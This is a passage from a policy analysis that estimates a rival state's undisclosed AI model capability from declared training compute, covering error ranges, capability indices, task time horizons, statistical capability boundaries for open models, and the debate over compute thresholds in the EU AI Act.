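On the published scale, that is an ECI score of about 149.

### Combining four errors

The table lists four ways the rival's effective compute could differ from the declared figure. These errors multiply, so it is easier to work with their base-10 logarithms, which add.

| Source of error | Assumed factor | Power of ten |
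|---|---|---|
| The 30% margin in the EU's counting rules | 1.3 | 0.11 |
| Work left out of the declaration | Up to 2 | 0.3 |
| A recipe better or worse than average | About 3 | 0.5 |
| A six-month-old curve | 3.2 | 0.5 |

If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel out. The analyst adds their squares and takes the square root:

√(0.11² + 0.3² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.78

The combined error of 0.78 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 6, which gives a range from 8 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If all four errors are in the same direction, they add up to 1.41 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 26. Removing the 30% margin would lower the combined error only from 0.78 to 0.77.

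The errors may not be independent. If the rival distilled its model from a stronger one, the declaration would leave out the stronger model's training, and the rival's recipe would also look unusually efficient. Both errors would make the analyst underestimate the model. But leaving work out causes no error if the developers whose models the analyst used to fit the curve left out the same kind of work.

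The threefold allowance for the recipe may be too small. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between major developers' models at the 10th and 90th percentiles, or about 6.4-fold on either side of the middle. Using 6.4 instead of 3 raises the combined factor from 6 to 10.

### From compute to months of progress

At a slope of 0.18, a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to a gain of 0.41 capability units. The combined error is therefore about 0.32 units (8 ECI points) if the individual errors are independent, and 0.58 units (14 points) if they are all in the same direction.

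Ho and colleagues found that the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that pace, 0.32 units is about 7 months of progress and 0.58 units is about 13 months.

When the team allowed for one change in the trend, however, the rate rose from 0.352 units a year to 0.689 in April 2024. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to the same month. Progress may have sped up again since. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this well because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found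 most informative.

| Pace of the frontier | Independent errors (0.32 units) | All in the same direction (0.58 units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 units a year | 7 months | 13 months |
| 0.69 units a year (after April 2024) | 6 months | 10 months |
| 1.38 units a year (twice as fast again) | 3 months | 5 months |

At the faster pace, the same error in capability equals fewer months of frontier progress, but the estimate is no more accurate. If faster progress comes from better methods, a six-month-old curve will also be further out of date.

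### Why the central estimate has to move

The range of 8 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP is centered on the declared figure, but two of the four errors bias the estimate downward. An honest developer that leaves work out declares too little compute, and an old curve gives too low an estimate because training methods keep improving. An analyst who only widened the range would still underestimate the model on average.

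To correct for the curve's age, the analyst multiplies the declared compute by 3.2. The rival may have left out nothing or as much compute as it declared, so the analyst also multiplies by 1.4, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. The result is 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which gives:

2.60 + 0.18 × ln(3.2 × 1.4) = 2.87

The estimate for the invented model is an ECI score of about 155. For comparison, Epoch AI gives a score of 154 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released three months before the invented model was finished.

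These corrections also shrink the remaining errors. The compute left out is now uncertain by 0.15 in either direction. The correction for age is uncertain by 0.35, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 50 times a year. The new total is:

√(0.11² + 0.15² + 0.5² + 0.35²) = 0.64

This is a factor of 4.3, or 0.26 capability units. Effective compute now ranges from about 5 × 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, so the declared figure is at the bottom of the range. The range has no exact probability because it combines an 80% interval with rough guesses. If the analyst treats 0.26 units as one standard deviation of a bell curve, the rival's model has about an 80% chance of being more capable than GPT-5 and a 22% chance of scoring above 160.

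### From capability to task length

A capability of 2.87 means little by itself. Ho and colleagues relate their scale to METR's time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes half the time. With the horizon in minutes, their formula is:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The estimate gives a time horizon of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, whose measured horizon is about 4 minutes. For GPT-5 it gives 3 hours, somewhat above the 2 hours 17 minutes reported in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

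| Estimate for the rival's model | Capability | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.61 | 2.6 hours |
| Central | 2.87 | 6.8 hours |
| High | 3.13 | 18 hours |

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to about 60% of the models in METR's data and tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). Single benchmarks were usually worse predictors, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data.

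The unexplained 15% adds some error. If the models' horizons were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between GPT-4's and GPT-5's, the formula would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5.

The R² does not cover errors in the time horizons. METR (2026) says that its limited selection of about 230 tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon.

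Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always represent the same gain in ability, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the formula treats them as equal. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length. The rival's estimated range is above 30 minutes, but the formula also depends on older models with horizons of a few minutes.

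The formula is least trustworthy for the newest models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the high estimate of 18 hours exceeds what it can measure reliably. For Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 174, the formula gives about 125 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

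### Benchmark tasks and real work

A rival's model with a time horizon of 6.8 hours might still be unable to do most of an office worker's day. METR's tasks are self-contained and mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check most of the results. The people METR timed were skilled but new to the task, so their times are closer to a new contractor's than to those of someone who knows the project. METR also found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

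A horizon also averages over tasks that vary widely in difficulty. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

Companies' internal figures suggest benchmarks can greatly overstate AI performance on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths inferred from ECI scores with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

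Part of the gap may reflect the tasks researchers choose to delegate, some of which may be impossible. Naam discusses this objection. But a government that used the formula's horizon to forecast real work could overestimate its rival's capabilities many times over.

Comparing the rival's model with a domestic one avoids much of this problem. If the rival's model probably scores about 155, the government can test a domestic model with a similar score on real tasks, giving it the tools and inference budget the rival might use.

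### Estimating one dangerous skill

A government may care more about one skill, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, than about general capability. A model's score in one field can differ from its overall score. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that scores 160 on the mathematics index but 155 overall. If a 5-point gap were typical, the error for a single skill would be about 8 points instead of 6. A rival that trained its model specifically for that skill could exceed the forecast by much more.

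In cybersecurity, by contrast, the lag is longer than average. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, is six to seven months behind the best closed models. An analyst who assumed the general index's average lag of four months would therefore have overestimated GLM-5.3's hacking ability.

Even so, the model was capable enough to be dangerous. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, it studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human help and for about $1,000 each. An estimate of how far a rival trails the frontier is not enough to determine whether its model can do something like this. The analyst also needs to know roughly what score a model needs before it can carry out the attack,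 which the government can investigate with its own models.

### The most useful extra fact

The table shows how much each additional fact would reduce the corrected error, assuming that it removed the relevant uncertainty completely.

| Extra fact | Remaining error in compute | Months at 0.55 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Factor of 4.3 | 5.8 |
| An exact count of the declared operations | Factor of 4.3 | 5.7 |
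| A full list of the work left out, with its compute | Factor of 4.2 | 5.6 |
| An up-to-date curve for the average developer | Factor of 3.4 | 4.8 |
| The recipe's efficiency relative to the average | Factor of 2.5 | 3.6 |
| The score of a recent model trained with the same recipe | Factor of 1.5 | 1.7 |

The test score helps most because it shows what the rival's current methods achieve with a known amount of compute. It removes the errors that come from the recipe and the old curve. The government could get this score itself by testing a smaller model from the same generation, if the rival released one and declared its compute under the same rules.

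The factor of 1.5 is a best case, because a developer may change its post-training between two models, as DeepSeek did before the July version of V4-Flash. If changes between the tested model and the declared one could introduce another factor of two of error, the remaining error would be a factor of about 2.3, which is still smaller than the error left by any other fact in the table.

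## Whether declared compute sets an upper limit on capability

A government cannot work out a strict upper limit on the capability of a rival's model from its declared training compute, but it can estimate a score that nearly all past models with the same compute stayed below. Among open-weight models, this boundary has stayed fairly stable on most of the benchmarks researchers checked. But it has risen steeply in mathematics, and the models used to estimate it were trained with much less compute than a rival's strongest model probably would be.

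### What a strict limit would require

A strict limit would be a level of capability that no model trained with the declared compute could exceed. Scaling laws give a similar limit on loss for a single training recipe. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, for example, a model trained with 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP has a loss of at least about 1.92, however the compute is divided between model size and data. To turn this minimum loss into a limit on what a rival's model can do, a government would need to know four more things.

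To treat declared compute as an upper limit on a rival's capability, a state would need to know that the declaration was complete. A developer following the EU's counting rules can leave out a parent model that took several times as much compute as the declared one. Without inspections, only the rival country's total computing capacity limits how much compute could be omitted. China's capacity could supply about 160 times the 5 × 10^25 FLOP declared in the worked estimate in 90 days.

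The government would also need to know how good the rival's training recipe could be. Suppose that in August 2025 two states had capped training runs at 10^25 FLOP to keep their models less capable than GPT-5, which had used more than six times that much. The cap would have failed within a year, because DeepSeek's July 2026 version of V4-Flash scored higher than GPT-5 and was trained with about a quarter of the permitted compute.

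The states could lower the cap every year, but they wouldn't know how far. At the top of Ho's range, the compute needed for a given ability falls 50-fold a year. To keep models below GPT-5 for two years at that rate, the states would have to lower the cap to 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a quarter of what Alibaba used for Qwen-7B in 2023. Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to gradually weaken the link between compute and risk, but reasoning training then produced, within months, a gain equivalent to using about ten times more compute.

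Declared compute would set an upper limit on capability only if the rival also stopped improving the model after declaring it and limited the compute it spent on each task. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists fine-tuning and inference among the ways to raise a model's abilities with little or no extra training compute. Counting the rival's chips would do little to limit the compute it spent on one important task.

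Finally, declared compute would set an upper limit only if the rival's model gained nothing from stronger models. If the rival distils its model from a stronger one, the limit depends partly on the stronger model, whose training compute the rival may not know. The rival's model could also call a stronger one as a tool while working, which would add nothing to its training compute.

Inspectors could in principle confirm most of these points, but they could not determine how efficient future training methods might be. Any strict limit on capability would therefore apply only to known methods.

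### A statistical boundary for open models

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates a weaker kind of limit, called a capability boundary. This is the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute do not exceed.

Most of their data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested thousands of open-weight models in the same way until March 2025. They also tested about 2,400 other models released between April 2024 and March 2026. Many entries are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models. The main analysis includes 633 versions of Llama 3 8B, for example, all plotted at the compute Meta used to pre-train the original. The best of them show what post-training has achieved with that model so far.

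For each benchmark, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve:

q = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

Here q is the boundary score and z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute. The function σ, which the Epoch Capabilities Index also uses, rises from 0 to 1. The curve therefore starts at y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L, and a and β set where and how steeply it rises. The researchers did not allow β to be negative, so the curve cannot fall as compute increases.

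An ordinary fit would run through the middle of the data. To place the curve near the top, Zhang and colleagues penalized errors unequally. A model above the curve adds 0.98 times its distance to the total error, and a model below adds only 0.02 times its distance. (They smoothed this rule slightly to make it easier to compute.)

Suppose 1,000 models used the same compute. Raising the boundary a little reduces the error for the models above it and increases the error for those below. The fit weights errors above the boundary by 0.98 and errors below it by 0.02, so the two effects balance when 20 models are above and 980 are below (20 × 0.98 = 980 × 0.02). About 2% of the models in the fit therefore exceed the boundary by design.

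Zhang and colleagues had good reasons not to use the highest score. The highest score tends to rise as people test more models, even if training methods stay the same, and one unusual result can determine it. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best version scored 8%. The researchers did not investigate why, but such isolated results can come from tuning a model to the test or from leaked questions.

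Although a developer planning its budget can safely ignore such outliers, a government that wants an upper limit has to account for them, because one genuine outlier could be the dangerous model.

The table gives the estimated boundaries at 10^24 FLOP.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Held for the next period's models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Less well in the earliest test |
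| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult competition mathematics | 54% | No, newer models exceeded it too often |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps about a story | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |

### Tests on later models

To see whether a boundary would hold for new models, the team divided the leaderboard entries into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the others lasted three months each. The team fitted the curve to one period's models and counted how many of the next period's models stayed below it.

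On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Even a 2-point drop matters for an upper limit, because at 96%, twice as many models as intended exceed the curve.

The predicted share was off by an average of 2.2 points across the six benchmarks. A flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points, so knowing the compute helped somewhat.

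The newly tested models allowed a check over a longer period, since some came out a year after the leaderboard closed. The old boundaries remained above the best scores on most benchmarks. The main exceptions were again in mathematics, where several models scored well above the boundary. The mathematics boundary had risen mainly among models trained with the most compute, the range that matters most for judging a frontier rival.

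Zhang and colleagues also estimated that, between the beginning and end of their data, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Larger models kept a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on stored knowledge. An upper estimate might therefore stay valid longer for abilities that require a lot of knowledge than for mathematical reasoning.

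These figures hold model size constant rather than compute, so they overstate how much the capability limit rose at a given level of compute. Meta trained Llama 2 13B on 2 trillion tokens in 2023, which took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B used roughly nine times as much compute a year later.

Leaked test questions could explain part of the rise in mathematics scores. The team tested this by comparing 90 models' scores on the 2025 AIME competition with their scores on an older set of problems. Models released after the competition did slightly better on it than their scores on the older problems predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This check could not detect leaks from the older set, which all the models might have seen.

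### Applying the boundary to a secret frontier model

A government could not read a rival's upper limit directly off these curves. The largest base models that appear often in the leaderboard data, such as Llama 3 70B, were trained with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP or less. A declaration of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be about eight times higher. Zhang and colleagues tested their curves only within ranges of compute that both periods covered, so they have not shown that the curves hold beyond them.

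The newly tested models do little to fill this gap. The paper's breakdown by base model lists the bases of 1,222 of them, and none of those bases has more than 34 billion parameters. Nearly nine in ten of the 1,222 models have bases with fewer than 10 billion.

The team also fitted curves to Epoch AI's smaller collection of frontier models, which includes many closed ones. The boundary on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with compute. The team saw no gain from more compute on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of AIME, so a compute figure would have given no useful limit on those tests.

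The 2% figure is also a poor guide to state laboratories, because many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned models from hobbyists and small teams. A leading state laboratory that can spend months on post-training is probably much more likely than a random entry to exceed the boundary. The researchers warn that the true boundary could be higher if their data underrepresent an unusually efficient family of models, as they would if a state kept its training method secret.

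Even if the 2% were right for each model, a government would often be watching more than one. With 35 models whose results were independent, the chance that at least one exceeded the boundary would be:

1 − 0.98^35 = 51%

Distillation and long reasoning can also take a model past the boundary. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 49% on GPQA Diamond with about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, while Zhang's boundary for GPQA is 42% at 10^24 FLOP. The comparison is loose because GPQA Diamond contains only some of the GPQA questions. DeepSeek's model also reasoned at length before answering, though a rival would presumably let its model do so too.

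A single boundary might also miss a specialized model. When the researchers reduced the six scores to three underlying abilities, the boundary rose clearly with compute only for the first and was almost flat for the other two.

The method is still useful for models a government can test. By testing only informative models, the team recovered nearly the same boundaries at about a fifth of the full testing cost, so a government could afford to update them often. It could also use the boundaries to check declarations. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, suggests investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. The rival might have declared too little compute, or it might have a better training method.

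### The debate over compute thresholds

Supporters of compute thresholds use them for a less demanding purpose than setting an upper limit on capability. Heim and Koessler want only a first filter, and they accept that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous and that some trained with a lot may be harmless. They think measures of capability or effective compute would track risk better but are much harder to obtain, especially before training.

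*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) ranks three possible triggers for safety measures. A direct estimate of risk, such as the chance that a model helps someone carry out a major cyberattack, would be ideal but is still too unreliable. Capability tests come second, and the paper recommends that companies rely mainly on them. It describes compute as "a very imperfect proxy for risk", suitable only as an initial filter.

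*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) rejects fixed thresholds as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argues that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at a given scale, and that governments never justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Some known harms, such as toxic text and private data leaks, also get worse with scale in models trained with far less compute than either threshold.

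Hooker's examples include Falcon 180B and BLOOM, two large models that much smaller ones outperformed. Falcon is the stronger example. Training it on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or five times as much as Llama 3 8B, which outperforms it. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, but its developers trained it on only about 366 billion tokens. That took roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP, about half as much as Llama 3 8B, so BLOOM is better evidence against judging a model by its size than against judging it by its compute.

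In a later essay, Hooker argued that small models increasingly beat large ones on public leaderboards. Zhang and colleagues repeated her analysis on newer benchmarks and found that small models often beat larger ones in mathematics, but much less often on MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

Hooker would replace a fixed threshold with one that moves each year to catch a set percentage of new models, and would combine it with an index of several performance measures. Heim and Koessler reply that she raises relevant problems but overlooks the limited purpose of thresholds. Both sides agree that compute predicts capability imperfectly and that the relationship is changing. They disagree mainly about whether compute is good enough for a first selection of models.

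Heim and Koessler's answer is persuasive for a domestic regulator, because later tests can correct a poor first selection. A government judging a rival's secret model cannot run those tests, so Hooker's objections are stronger in that case.

### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act also does not treat compute as an upper limit. Its classification rule, *Article 51* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), concerns "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

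A developer can contest the classification under the European Commission's *Article 52* by submitting evidence that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the evidence is too weak, the Commission must reject the argument, and the classification stands.

The law does not presume that models below the threshold are free of systemic risk. The Commission can designate one as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself since August 2, 2026.

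The Act expects the Commission to update the threshold as technology changes, but experts have reasons both to lower it and to raise it. Lowering it would catch capable models that fall below a fixed threshold as training becomes more efficient. Raising it would ease the strain on the regulator as more developers can afford to cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10^26. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the strictest duties.

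Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They think compute is best used to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models and becomes less suitable over time for identifying a fixed level of capability. The higher threshold would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, which weakens the case for it. DeepSeek's V4-Flash is below even the current threshold.

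In February 2026, an internal document showed that the European Commission had given low priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold but that the Commission had not committed to one. A package of amendments to the AI Act that summer left the main obligations for general-purpose models generally unchanged, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026).

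### Does high compute guarantee high capability?

Declared compute doesn't set a lower limit either. Meta published enough detail about Llama 3.1 405B for Epoch AI to be confident that its training compute was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Five months after Llama's release, DeepSeek released V3, which used about an eleventh as much compute. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 scored 59% on GPQA Diamond and Llama 3.1 405B scored 51%.

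If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, five months of progress accounts for a factor of only 2.6. DeepSeek would have had to be at least four times as efficient as Meta to account for the rest of the difference.

Meta's largest model also gained relatively little over its smaller ones. It used 53 times as much compute as the 8-billion-parameter version, which corresponds to a gain of only about 12 ECI points at the low slope that Ho and colleagues measured for the Llama 3.1 family.

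Zhang and colleagues found similar reversals among base models, which developers have only pre-trained. Those trained with more compute often scored lower than others trained with less. The best scores after post-training rose with compute much more consistently, so they concluded that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts initial performance.

A government should be careful about dismissing a large model that does badly in tests, because its developer may have spent little on post-training and could improve it later at a small fraction of the original cost. A state could also exploit the weak link between compute and capability by truthfully declaring an enormous training run that produced a mediocre model. Rivals that took the figure as proof of strength would overestimate the state's capabilities.
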